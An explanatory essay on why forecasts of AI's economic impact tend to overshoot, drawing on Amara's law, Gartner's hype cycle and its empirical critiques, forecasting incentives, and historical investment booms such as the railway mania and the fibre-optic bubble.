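# Why forecasts of rapid economic change from AI often overshoot: the hype cycle and the Big Data precedent

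## What it means for an economic forecast about technology to overshoot

An economic forecast about a technology is a prediction of how it will affect output, productivity, jobs or prices, and by when. The forecast overshoots if, at the stated date, the effect has not arrived, is smaller than predicted or has reached fewer uses. Forecasters predicted large effects from Big Data, the analysis of very large collections of digital records, around 2011. They have done the same for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The hype cycle, published by the consultancy Gartner, is a model of how such expectations rise and fall. Forecasters also undershoot, by predicting effects that are too small or too late.

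### Technologies and productivity

Many of the largest forecasts concern general-purpose technologies. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for the term: people adopt the technology widely, it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it, and the core technology keeps improving. Its past examples include printing, the steam engine, electricity and the computer.

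The light bulb and the electric dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into current, raised productivity in different ways. Better lighting raised output per hour in almost every workplace, but once every workplace had bulbs, productivity went back to growing at its old rate, from a higher level. With the dynamo, factory owners first replaced driving belts with wires and motors, which saved energy, and later found that they could lay out production differently. Each change temporarily raised productivity growth, and because these periods overlapped, growth stayed high for longer. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, see clear signs that generative AI resembles the dynamo. The resemblance is some guide to how large the effect may eventually be, but very little guide to its timing, and they expect the productivity gain to take a long time.

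Forecasters quote two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, where capital means the machines, buildings and software that people work with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What’s the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?* compares them using imaginary firms that dig trenches. At the first firm, ten people dig a mile a day by hand. At the second, two people with an excavator dig the same mile, so labour productivity is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so TFP is the same at both firms. A third firm, with two people and the same excavator, digs a mile and a half. Its TFP is 50% higher, perhaps because its managers schedule the work better. AI needs expensive chips and data centres, and heavy spending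 on such equipment can raise output per hour while TFP hardly moves.

Adoption is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much of their work those users do with it. If all twenty people in an office open an AI assistant once a month, adoption is complete but intensity is close to zero. Diffusion, the spread of a technology over time, covers both.

Many people can use a technology without using it for much of their work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay puts the corresponding gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which would mean that each hour of use yielded a quarter more output.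 The same survey data suggested that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which reached 20% of adults within three years of its first mass-market release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot and that the comparison leaves out hours of use. They think generative AI may have spread more slowly on some measures.

### From a capability to national output

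A forecaster who predicts a country's economic growth from what a machine can do assumes a chain of events linking the two. The table lists those events for a hypothetical bookkeeping program.

| Link in the chain | Example | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers show a capability | A model answers accountancy exam questions correctly | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| A company makes a dependable product | The program sorts real invoices with few errors | Trials with professionals on real work |
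| Firms adopt it | Half of accounting firms buy the program | Surveys of firms and workers |
| Staff use it intensively | The program handles most invoices instead of a few | Share of work hours |
| Firms reorganise around it | Each accountant takes on more clients, and firms change whom they hire | Studies of individual firms |
| National output rises | The country produces more per hour worked | Productivity and GDP statistics |

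The stages follow this order only roughly, since developers revise the product when early users find faults. But evidence about one stage is weak evidence about later ones. Narayanan makes this point in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, which pair each stage with its own measure: benchmarks for methods, trials for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the stage at which organisations adapt.

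Two cases from the essay show the chain breaking early. OpenAI's model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. The exam rewards subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, but covers little of what lawyers do all day, so the score was a poor guide to the model's value in a law firm. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That input helped identify sepsis in historical records because doctors had prescribed the drugs to treat it, but it was no use for warning doctors before they began treatment.

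Later links can fail even when the product works. Suppose researchers have already shown a capability, and each of the five remaining links has an 80% chance of being in place by the forecast date if the previous one is. The chance that all five are in place is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the forecast would probably be wrong even though each step was likely.

The United States in 2026 is an example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe rapid progress in models and fast-growing adoption, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and the effect on aggregate productivity growth looks small so far. They think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. On this evidence, a forecast that AI would advance rapidly and clearly raise national productivity by now was right about the progress in capability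 but too early about productivity.

Economists who expect strong progress in AI do not necessarily expect strong economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists, people with a record of accurate forecasting and members of the public to forecast both. On average, the economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030. Their median forecast for annual GDP growth was still only 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical medium-run projections by government and private forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their written reasons, which included long delays with earlier technologies, work that still depends on people, and limits on the supply of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement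 about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

### Four kinds of error

A forecast can miss on its date, its size, the breadth of use it assumes or the direction of the effect.

Forecasters can easily get a date wrong because an outcome can be obvious long before it is near. Paul Saffo, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future, had a rule for this from a cowboy he knew as a child: "never mistake a clear view for a short distance" (Adler, 1997, *InfoWorld Futures Project Interview*). Self-driving cars are an example. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars relied on a similar loop, in which better driving brought in better data, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took more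 than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

Forecasts can overestimate or underestimate the size of an effect. In *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, Ridley quotes a forecast that was far too low. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998 that by about 2005 the internet would clearly have had no greater effect on the economy than the fax machine. At the forecast date, an error of size can be hard to tell from an error of date. If a forecaster expects a 10% gain by 2030 and statisticians then measure 3%, the rest may come later or never, and only later figures can show which.

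Forecasters overestimate how widely a technology will be used when they generalise from the uses where it has done well. Narayanan and Kapoor took part in a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or how risky a customer is to insure. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and the reviewers found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Newer methods worked elsewhere, but for decisions with serious consequences, organisations had stayed with models they could understand.

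A forecast makes an error of direction when it predicts the opposite of what happens. Saffo recalled in the 1997 interview that, three years earlier, people had called the internet the death of advertising. Saffo expected the opposite, since people with too much information depend more on signals of what is reliable. Saffo also thought computers would create more middlemen, because cheaper transactions leave room for new ones, and pointed to Amazon, then a young bookseller. The fashionable view by then was that computers would eliminate middlemen.

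### Potential estimates, scenarios and forecasts

Before anyone can call a forecast wrong, it has to be a forecast. Three different kinds of statement circulate under that name. Here is one invented claim about accounting in all three forms:

- Potential estimate: "AI could save a fifth of the hours that accountants work."
- Scenario: "If four in five accounting firms use AI for most routine work by 2032, output per hour in the industry will be 15% higher than in 2026."
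- Forecast: "There is a 30% probability that official statistics for 2032 will show output per hour in accounting at least 10% above its 2026 level."

The potential estimate has no date or adoption rate, so if accountants save almost nothing by 2032, its author can reply that firms have not used the technology fully. The scenario has a date, but readers can check it only if its condition comes true, and its author has not said how likely that is. Only the last version commits the forecaster to a claim that readers can check in 2032. Even then, one outcome proves little about a 30% probability, so judging the forecaster requires many such forecasts. Some professionals use the word "forecast" more loosely. Saffo described forecasting as mapping a "cone of uncertainty", the range of outcomes that could follow from the present.

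Well-known figures about AI often belong to the first kind. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that generative AI could add 0.5% to 0.9% a year to US labour productivity, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could add 1.5 percentage points a year. Both estimates describe what could happen, and the paper adds that the gains will not come automatically. It also repeats a claim that AI could double labour productivity, but the accompanying figures do not support this. Average growth was 1.4% a year, so another 1.5 points would roughly double the growth rate, to 2.9%. At that rate, productivity itself would take about 24 years to double.

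Scenarios can be misread in a similar way. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues put annual growth in 2050 at 3.5% if AI progress is "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They gave that scenario a 14% probability, and even within it their 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%. A headline that drops the condition makes the 3.5% look like an unconditional forecast. Politicians' statements about what is possible can likewise be misread as predictions. When scientists released the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Bill Clinton called it "conceivable" that our children's children would know cancer only as a constellation. Ridley recalls that ten years later plenty of critics were calling the project hype, although Clinton had spoken only of a possibility, and one two generations away.

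### Amara's law

The best-known generalisation about such errors is Amara's law: people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the saying to 1978, but its origin is less certain. Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade, told Ridley that it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s. By 2001 people were crediting the line to Saffo. In *Amara's law*, Atkins (2001) reposted a correction emailed by a member of the institute's staff, who also mentioned that colleagues disagreed about the exact wording. Amara did not choose the name. By Saffo's account, he was uncomfortable with it and regarded the idea as an obvious observation and a rule of thumb.

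Others had expressed the idea before Amara. The computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider was already calling it "a modern maxim" in 1965. Futility Closet prints his version beside Amara's. Saffo traced vaguer forms to the early 1900s and credited Amara with stating the idea crisply and applying it to business forecasting.

There are economic reasons to expect both early disappointment and long-run surprise. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026), a column by the economist Shane Greenstein, attributes the disappointment to ordinary obstacles such as purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training, and staff reluctant to change their routines. It attributes the surprise to many firms experimenting at once and building on one another's results, which nobody can plan from the start. Greenstein's example is digital music. The MP3 format made songs small enough to send over a network, and the file-sharing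 service Napster showed that people wanted to get music that way, but there were no licences and no workable way to pay. Lawsuits and falling revenues followed, and an observer could reasonably have decided that the technology had been oversold. Over the next two decades, Apple's iTunes and then streaming services changed how people make, find and pay for music.

One example chosen afterwards cannot establish a law, and versions of this one differ on how long the short and long runs are. According to Licklider's maxim, people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates used two years and ten in a 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, cited by the quotation site WIST (2023). Ridley thinks people expect too much of the first ten years, too little of the first 20, and get it about right at 15. A forecast for five years ahead will therefore probably be too low according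 to Licklider and too high according to Ridley. Without fixed dates, a believer can assign every disappointment to the short run and every success to the long run, and can claim that a technology that never amounts to anything just needs more time. To test the law, someone would have to fix the two horizons in advance, collect forecasts made at the time, including those for technologies that failed, and count how many were too high and too low at each horizon.

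## The Gartner hype cycle and how often technologies follow it

Like Amara's law, Gartner's hype cycle describes early overestimation followed by later success, but it is more specific. It names the stages in between, and Gartner has attached adoption levels and numbers of years to them, so outsiders can test it. Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first chart in 1995 for a single research report. Colleagues and clients liked it, and Gartner soon began publishing a chart of emerging technologies every year. It also publishes charts for particular fields, including AI. Every chart has the same curve, and Gartner's analysts decide each year where to place each technology on it.

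### The five phases

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) starts the curve at the Technology Trigger, a breakthrough, demonstration or press release that gets a technology noticed, usually before there is a usable product. Press coverage then raises expectations to the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Early products are expensive and awkward. A Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, although Linden and Fenn expected its chip to eventually cost about $5. Start-ups crowd into the market near the peak, and more and more firms look into the technology, but most do not act.

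In the Trough of Disillusionment, the faults of the first products have become obvious, some early trials have failed in public and the press has lost interest. Suppliers merge or close, and the survivors use feedback from early customers to improve their products. On the Slope of Enlightenment, a wider range of firms learns where the technology is useful, and newer versions need less tailoring. At the Plateau of Productivity, mainstream firms adopt the technology.

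Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted a technology while it is in the trough, and the plateau starts when roughly 30% have. The boom and the crash therefore both come before most potential users have adopted it.

Linden and Fenn distinguish three speeds at which technologies pass through the cycle. Normal technologies take five to eight years. "Fast-track" ones take two to four, because they are simple, valuable and run on equipment people already have, as text messaging did. "Long-fuse" technologies take one or two decades, because they need new infrastructure, scarce skills or changes in how firms work. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to spread from research organisations into ordinary use, partly because of a shortage of skills. Linden and Fenn counted AI among the long-fuse technologies and thought that fascination with it far exceeded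 its capabilities.

The range is two to twenty years, so the curve alone is very little help in forecasting dates. Gartner's charts therefore include a separate estimate of how long each technology will take to reach mainstream adoption.

Analysts place a technology on the hype cycle by consensus. Early in the cycle they go mostly by the amount of hype, and later they give more weight to performance and adoption. A technology can hold two positions at once if it has more than one use. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope of enlightenment for call centres and in the trough of disillusionment for desktop computers.

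### An early wave and a later S-curve

Researchers usually draw the adoption of a technology as an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens and levels off. Gartner's curve adds a rise and fall in expectations before it. Linden and Fenn attribute the first rise mainly to speculation in the media and the second to better products and growing adoption.

Campani and Vaglio (2014), in *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, turned this into equations for technologies that come out of basic science. They assume that the total number of research papers in a new field, C(t), grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a limit k:

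C(t) = k / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here r is the growth rate and t₀ is the midpoint. The number of papers per year, N(t), is the slope of this curve. It has the shape of a bell, with its peak at t₀. Engineers draw on everything that scientists have found out so far, so Campani and Vaglio make the number of patents per year proportional to the total number of papers, after a delay t*. The hype curve is the sum of the two:

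H(t) = N(t) + p × C(t − t*)

The sum does not always have a trough. Campani and Vaglio scale the curves so that papers peak at 1 and patents level off at 0.5. With this scaling, algebra shows that the curve dips and recovers only if r × t* is greater than ln 8, or about 2.1, which means that patents must lag behind papers by more than three times the period in which the early output of papers doubles. If the lag is shorter, patents rise soon enough to prevent the dip, and the curve falls from its peak to the plateau.

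Campani and Vaglio tested the model on organic light-emitting diodes, which are used in screens. Research took off in 1990 and patenting in 1995. Papers peaked and patents levelled off, as the model predicts, but there was no trough. Papers also peaked before patents levelled off in several other fields, such as the superconductor magnesium diboride. These data support the idea of two waves more than they support the trough, which also depends on how the modeller scales papers against patents, since the two have no common unit.

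Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, object that the vertical axis of Gartner's curve sometimes stands for visibility and sometimes for expectations. These can move in opposite directions, for example when a scandal makes a technology more visible but lowers expectations for it. Shi and Herniman also say that researchers have not explained how the hype curve relates to the S-curve of adoption.

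### The exceptions Gartner lists

Linden and Fenn write that most technologies will "inevitably" go through overenthusiasm and disillusionment, but they also describe many that skip those phases or never reach the plateau of productivity.

| What happens to the technology | Examples given in 2003 |
|---|---|
| It spreads with little fanfare, skipping the peak and the trough ("fast-track") | Instant messaging, text messaging |
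| It keeps cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment ("phoenix") | AI, intelligent agents, biometrics |
| It works, but too few people want it ("ghost") | Interactive television, video on demand |
| A competitor replaces it before the plateau ("extinct") | Analogue high-definition television |
| It becomes a feature of other products ("embedded") | Push technology, which sends users information without a request |
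| It shrinks to a niche | Expert systems, virtual reality, fuzzy logic |
| It splits up, or merges with something else | Grid computing, data mining |

AI as a field is a phoenix, having already been through AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, are among the 1980s AI technologies that ended up in niches.

Some of these verdicts no longer hold. Video on demand, for example, is now an ordinary way to watch television. Linden and Fenn had allowed for this, writing that a ghost may come back, often as part of another technology.

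The list is a sensible description of what happens to inventions, but it makes the model much harder to refute, because it has categories for technologies that recover, die, linger, come back or skip the peak and trough altogether. To make predictions from it, a forecaster would need to know how common each path is, and Linden and Fenn give no figure more precise than "most".

### What outsiders found when they counted

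In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies. He found that few of the technologies had gone through a recognisable hype cycle, and that Gartner had missed most of the important technologies adopted since 2000 in their early stages.

The technologies on the 1995 chart alone had very different histories. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped remarking on it. Emergent computing vanished from public discussion. Speech recognition looked nearly finished, then took decades more to mature. Mullany's review is one experienced reader's judgement of what became of each technology, and another reader might classify some differently.

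Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for the sequence of peak, disappointment and recovery. Their findings did not fit well with Gartner's reports. They suggest that researchers keep the notion of hype, though not necessarily the hype cycle, by marking peaks and disappointments on ordinary life-cycle curves where they occur. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, had earlier analysed the energy and utilities charts from 2003 to 2009 as a series. Comparing editions tests the model, because a technology that follows it should move along the curve from one year to the next.

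In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024), The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth had gone from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Many others became widely used without going through this cycle. About six in ten of the technologies that fell into the trough of disillusionment did not recover.

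*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Truong, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies and reports that most of them moved through all five stages before achieving wide acceptance. This is hard to reconcile with The Economist's figure of a fifth. Truong gives no exact share and does not explain how the study distinguished the stages, so The Economist's figures are the better guide for now, though they are also estimates.

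Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they test different things. Shi and Herniman found that most empirical researchers had tried to confirm that hype exists, using patents, media coverage or online searches. They discuss a study by Alkemade and Suurs (2012), which examined several thousand public statements about what to expect from Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008 and found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three technologies it covered. But expectations can rise and fall whether or not a technology later succeeds. The evidence is much stronger for the first half of Gartner's curve than for the second.

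*Modeling Hype*, a conference paper, links expectations, media attention, adoption and technical progress in a feedback model. Its preliminary runs produce an overshoot in expectations like the one in Gartner's chart, so ordinary feedback could cause the pattern. Simulations cannot establish how often the pattern occurs, however, and the paper describes the empirical evidence as mixed.

### The odds for a technology in the trough

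Gartner's curve shows technologies recovering after the trough, but by The Economist's count only about four in ten do. A forecaster who knows only that a technology has fallen into the trough can therefore reasonably start with a 40% probability that it will recover.

Together, the two estimates from The Economist imply that half of technologies never fall into the trough, if both estimates describe the same set of technologies and rising again means reaching wide adoption. Of every 100 technologies, 20 complete the whole cycle. Those 20 would be the four in ten that climb out of the trough, so 50 must have fallen into it, and 30 of them stayed there.

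A technology's chance of recovery also falls the longer it stays in the trough. Suppose 100 technologies enter the trough together and 40 of them will eventually recover. Once 20 have recovered, 80 remain and only 20 of those will recover, so the chance for any one of them has dropped from 40% to 25%. The argument that a technology is merely in the trough is therefore weaker after many years than it was at the start.

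Forecasters usually have other information about a technology, and they should use it to adjust the 40% estimate. If sales are growing and customers are renewing their contracts, the chance of recovery is higher than 40%, even if press coverage is negative. The chance is probably lower if the technology needs an invention that nobody has made yet. The Economist also started from breakthrough technologies, so its figure may not apply to more ordinary products.

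### Selection, names and judgement

Counts based on Gartner's charts are weak evidence about technology in general, because Gartner chooses what to include. Gartner (2016) said it selected the entries on its emerging-technologies chart from more than 2,000 technologies. The 2024 chart had 25. If analysts favour technologies that people are already talking about, the charts will overrepresent hyped technologies and miss those that spread quietly. Mullany's finding that the charts overlooked important technologies in their early years is consistent with this.

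When an entry disappears from the chart, the technology may have matured or died, or Gartner may have dropped it to make room for another. Counting every disappearance as a failure makes the record look worse than it is, and leaving them all out makes it look better than it is.

The count of technologies that follow the cycle also depends on whether a similar technology with a new name is treated as a new one. Linden and Fenn listed "intelligent agents" as a phoenix in 2003. In 2026 Gartner places "agentic AI", meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Today's agents run on language models, which the earlier ones did not have. It is defensible to count the two as one technology that has returned to the peak after more than twenty years, or as an old technology that failed and a new one going through the cycle for the first time.

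Testing the hype cycle against Gartner's own charts is also partly circular. Analysts have to place every technology on the chart somewhere along the curve, even if it isn't following that curve, so a researcher who uses those positions as data is partly measuring how consistently the analysts apply their own model. Media coverage, patents and sales don't depend on the analysts' judgement, but each covers only part of what Gartner means by hype and maturity.

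### The chart as advice about investment

Fenn has defended the hype cycle as "a mirror held up to reality" rather than a prophecy. On this view, the chart is meant to help managers decide when to invest. Linden and Fenn's main lesson is that firms should not buy a technology because it is fashionable or ignore it because it no longer is. In its guide to the method, Gartner ties the decision to how much risk a client is willing to take. A bold firm may invest early and accept that some investments will fail, while a more moderate one will want a cost-benefit analysis first.

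The warning against buying at the peak is good advice even if few technologies complete the cycle. That is a fair reply to critics who treat the curve as a law that every technology must follow. Linden and Fenn also acknowledge the chart's limits and recommend other tools, such as scorecards, to firms that need to rank technologies.

The advice about the trough depends on how many technologies recover. Suppose a trial costs $1 million and is worthless unless the technology recovers. If nine in ten recover, the trial breaks even when a success is worth about $1.1 million, but if four in ten recover, a success has to be worth $2.5 million. A manager who trusts the shape of the curve will pay for too many trials. In the same guide, Gartner offers clients a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a claim about the future that outsiders can reasonably check.

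### Where Gartner has placed generative AI and agents

Generative AI first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024). In August 2023, Gartner announced that it had reached the Peak of Inflated Expectations for sales technology. Smithers (2023), in *the AI bubble, again*, shared the announcement on an academic mailing list, calling it interesting but saying that marketing insights were generally about as truthful as horoscopes. A year later, Gartner (2024) said generative AI was "over" the peak because businesses were shifting from excitement about the models to uses that would earn a return. By October 2026, Gartner (2026) described the main worries about generative AI as reliability and return on investment, no longer what the models could do.

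Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* places AI agents earlier in the cycle, at the peak, because only 17% of organisations have deployed them while more than 60% expect to within two years. It says fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses.

These positions do not fit well with the adoption levels that Linden and Fenn gave in 2003. They start the plateau at about 30%, but the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024, when Gartner moved it past the peak. Gartner's clients are organisations, and many firms still use AI lightly, so generative AI could have been on the plateau for individuals and near the peak for businesses. Agents do not fit even when adoption is measured among organisations. That figure is 17%, whereas Linden and Fenn expected almost no adoption at the peak and 5% in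 the trough. They allowed for rare technologies whose adoption takes off before or during the peak of hype, but warned that these are hard to spot in advance.

It is unclear what could have shown the 2023 placement to be wrong. If enthusiasm faded, generative AI was entering the trough on schedule, and if it kept growing, the peak was higher or longer than expected. Rapid adoption without disappointment would make generative AI a fast-track technology, and a collapse followed by another boom would make it a phoenix again. Better models would not count against the placement either, because models can improve while businesses lose patience with them.

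Technologies can even move backwards along the curve. Gartner placed cloud AI services, which let customers use AI over the internet, on the Slope of Enlightenment in 2023 but near the bottom of the trough in 2024, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). Gartner attributed the change to the many new services based on generative AI and to customers' trouble with their capacity, reliability and cost. That explanation is plausible, and analysts should revise a position when the market changes. But if a technology can move in either direction, its position this year does not determine where it should be next year.

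Gartner's placement of a technology on the hype cycle could be proved wrong if Gartner also published a measurable outcome and a date. For example, it might predict that the share of firms planning to increase their spending on generative AI would fall by a third within two years. Gartner does make some predictions like this separately from the curve. It expects organisations to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. A survey in early 2028 could prove that wrong, provided that Gartner and its critics agree on what counts as a project.

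## Why published expectations run ahead of results

Gartner's curve shows expectations rising faster than results but does not explain why. One reason is that many people who publish forecasts gain from high ones. Published expectations can also be too high even when every forecaster is honest, because journalists, managers and investors give some forecasts more attention than others.

### Who gains from a high estimate

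Companies have more reason to hire consultants when they expect a technology to upend their industry. Funk (2019) argues in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* that consultants therefore encourage clients to believe that new technologies make existing strategies and skills obsolete every few years. The number of such consultants had grown fivefold since 1970. Funk sees similar incentives at university press offices, which often imply that a product is close when the researchers know it is years or decades away, and at technology news sites, which depend on page views and publish some advertising made to look like news.

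An analyst can inflate an estimate using only defensible assumptions, and clients usually pay long before anyone can check the result. A typical estimate multiplies the share of tasks that a technology affects, the time it saves on each task and the share of firms that adopt it. If the analyst sets each of these 20% above the middle of its reasonable range, the estimate is 73% higher (1.2^3 = 1.73).

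An incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong. Funk listed electric vehicles as an overhyped technology because Tesla was losing money and sales were modest. Tesla has made a profit every year since 2020, and by 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids. Funk relies heavily on start-ups' losses as evidence, and in this case they were a poor guide.

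### Best cases and boldest forecasts

Developers choose what to demonstrate. If a robot succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a developer who films ten attempts has a 97% chance of recording at least one success. Viewers who see only a successful attempt cannot tell that the robot usually fails.

Analysts can make the same mistake when they generalise from a few successful companies. Funk gives the example of a report on AI in which the McKinsey Global Institute extrapolated from the reported success of DeepMind and Nest Labs, both owned by Google's parent company, to a 10% cut in total energy use in the United Kingdom and other countries. Funk could find no other evidence of such savings in data centres and homes. Even a real saving in a data centre would be weak evidence about a country's houses and factories, because a data centre has one operator and detailed records of its energy use.

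Journalists then choose which forecasts to report. In a simple example, a technology will raise output by 2% and ten economists estimate the effect. Their errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest estimate will average about 3.5%. If newspapers report only that one, readers get a figure that is on average about 1.5 points too high, even though the economists as a group are unbiased. With a hundred economists, the highest estimate would average about 4.5%, so the error in the reported figure grows as more people make forecasts.

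The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions about politics and economics over about two decades and found that the experts the media consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the others. Anyone who judges forecasters by their best-known failures will therefore underestimate how accurate forecasters are in general.

Claims also lose their qualifications as people repeat them. The earlier claim that AI could double labour productivity, for example, came from figures that supported only a doubling of its growth rate. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues measured this kind of exaggeration in health news by comparing 462 press releases from British universities with the underlying papers and the resulting newspaper stories. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the papers did. When a release did this, 81% of the stories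 did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases. However, exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage, so the universities may have gained little from them.

### Copying and late bad news

Managers often cannot judge a new technology themselves, so they watch their competitors. Say two companies announce large AI projects after promising trials. A third company's trial goes badly, but its manager assumes the other two have better information and goes ahead anyway. A fourth manager sees three companies investing and cannot tell that one of them did so despite a bad trial. Following the others is also safer for a manager's career, because if the project fails, everyone else has made the same mistake.

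*Opinion formation dynamics* (Hashemi, Gallay and Hongler, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which late bad news is enough to make enthusiasm for a new technology build and collapse, even if nobody misleads anyone. In the model, experts read from a shared pool of reports about the technology. Every report is favourable when it enters, because nobody has had time to find the drawbacks. If a report is still favourable when an expert reads it, a fresh one goes back into the pool, so at first nothing leaves and the pool keeps growing. As it grows, experts take longer to get to each report. Eventually the delay is long enough for the drawbacks to come to light, and the experts discard one report after another. The pool then empties quickly, which corresponds to the trough of the hype cycle.

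People with nothing to sell also overestimate early on. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels) uses a US Census Bureau survey from 2023 to 2026 to compare businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use. At first, adoption was slower than businesses expected. It was then faster for a short time, and has recently been close to their predictions. Unlike a consultant forecasting national output ten years ahead, these businesses were predicting their own behaviour and soon found out whether they were right.

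### Promises that attract money and allies

Forecasts can influence events long before anyone can check them. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that many ventures in science and technology depend on promises for momentum, especially those that need continued investment but have not yet shown any practical use. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) describe in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* how shared expectations guide research, attract investors and make a project look legitimate.

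A prediction can help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers and their suppliers came to plan their research around that pace, each expecting the others to keep up, which helped sustain the pace for decades.

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that the nanotechnology market would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. Funk writes that the government gave the field more than $20 billion, partly because of that forecast, but that the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most heavily promoted materials, was still far below $5 billion in 2019. Comparing the two market figures exaggerates the miss, because the forecast covered all of nanotechnology and the 2019 figure covers only two materials. Still, years of public funding had not created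 a large market for those materials. Funding can pay for experiments and bring suppliers together, but it can't guarantee that a material will be cheap enough to use.

Competition for funding also favours optimists. If two laboratories apply for the same grant and one promises a product in five years while the other says fifteen, the funder may well choose the first. A forecaster who then interviews people in the field will hear mostly from those whose promises won funding. Formal forecasters cannot easily avoid this bias because informal expectations already surround most technical work, as *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* emphasises.

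### The railway mania and the fibre-optic boom

Investment booms show what happens when many people act on such promises at once. In 1840s Britain, promoters of new railways offered the prospect of dividends of about 10%, which the best early lines had paid. Investors paid a small deposit on each share and owed the rest as construction went on. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, and from 1844 to 1847 Parliament authorised about 9,000 miles of line, some of it along competing routes. The companies then demanded the remaining payments, construction cost more than planned, and rival lines split the traffic. By 1850 share prices were about two thirds below their peak and typical dividends were around 3%. Companies never built about a third of the authorised lines, but the network had still grown from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000, and trains still run on much of it.

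In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid too much optical fibre. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. This had been roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, found that traffic was now doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic grows nearly 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days, but only eightfold if it doubles every year. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which reduced the number of fibres that companies needed.

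By 2002 only a few per cent of the new fibre was in use. Telecommunications shares had lost roughly $2 trillion in value, and two of the largest network owners, Global Crossing and WorldCom, had gone bankrupt, WorldCom after a huge accounting fraud. Other companies bought fibre cheaply and used it as traffic caught up.

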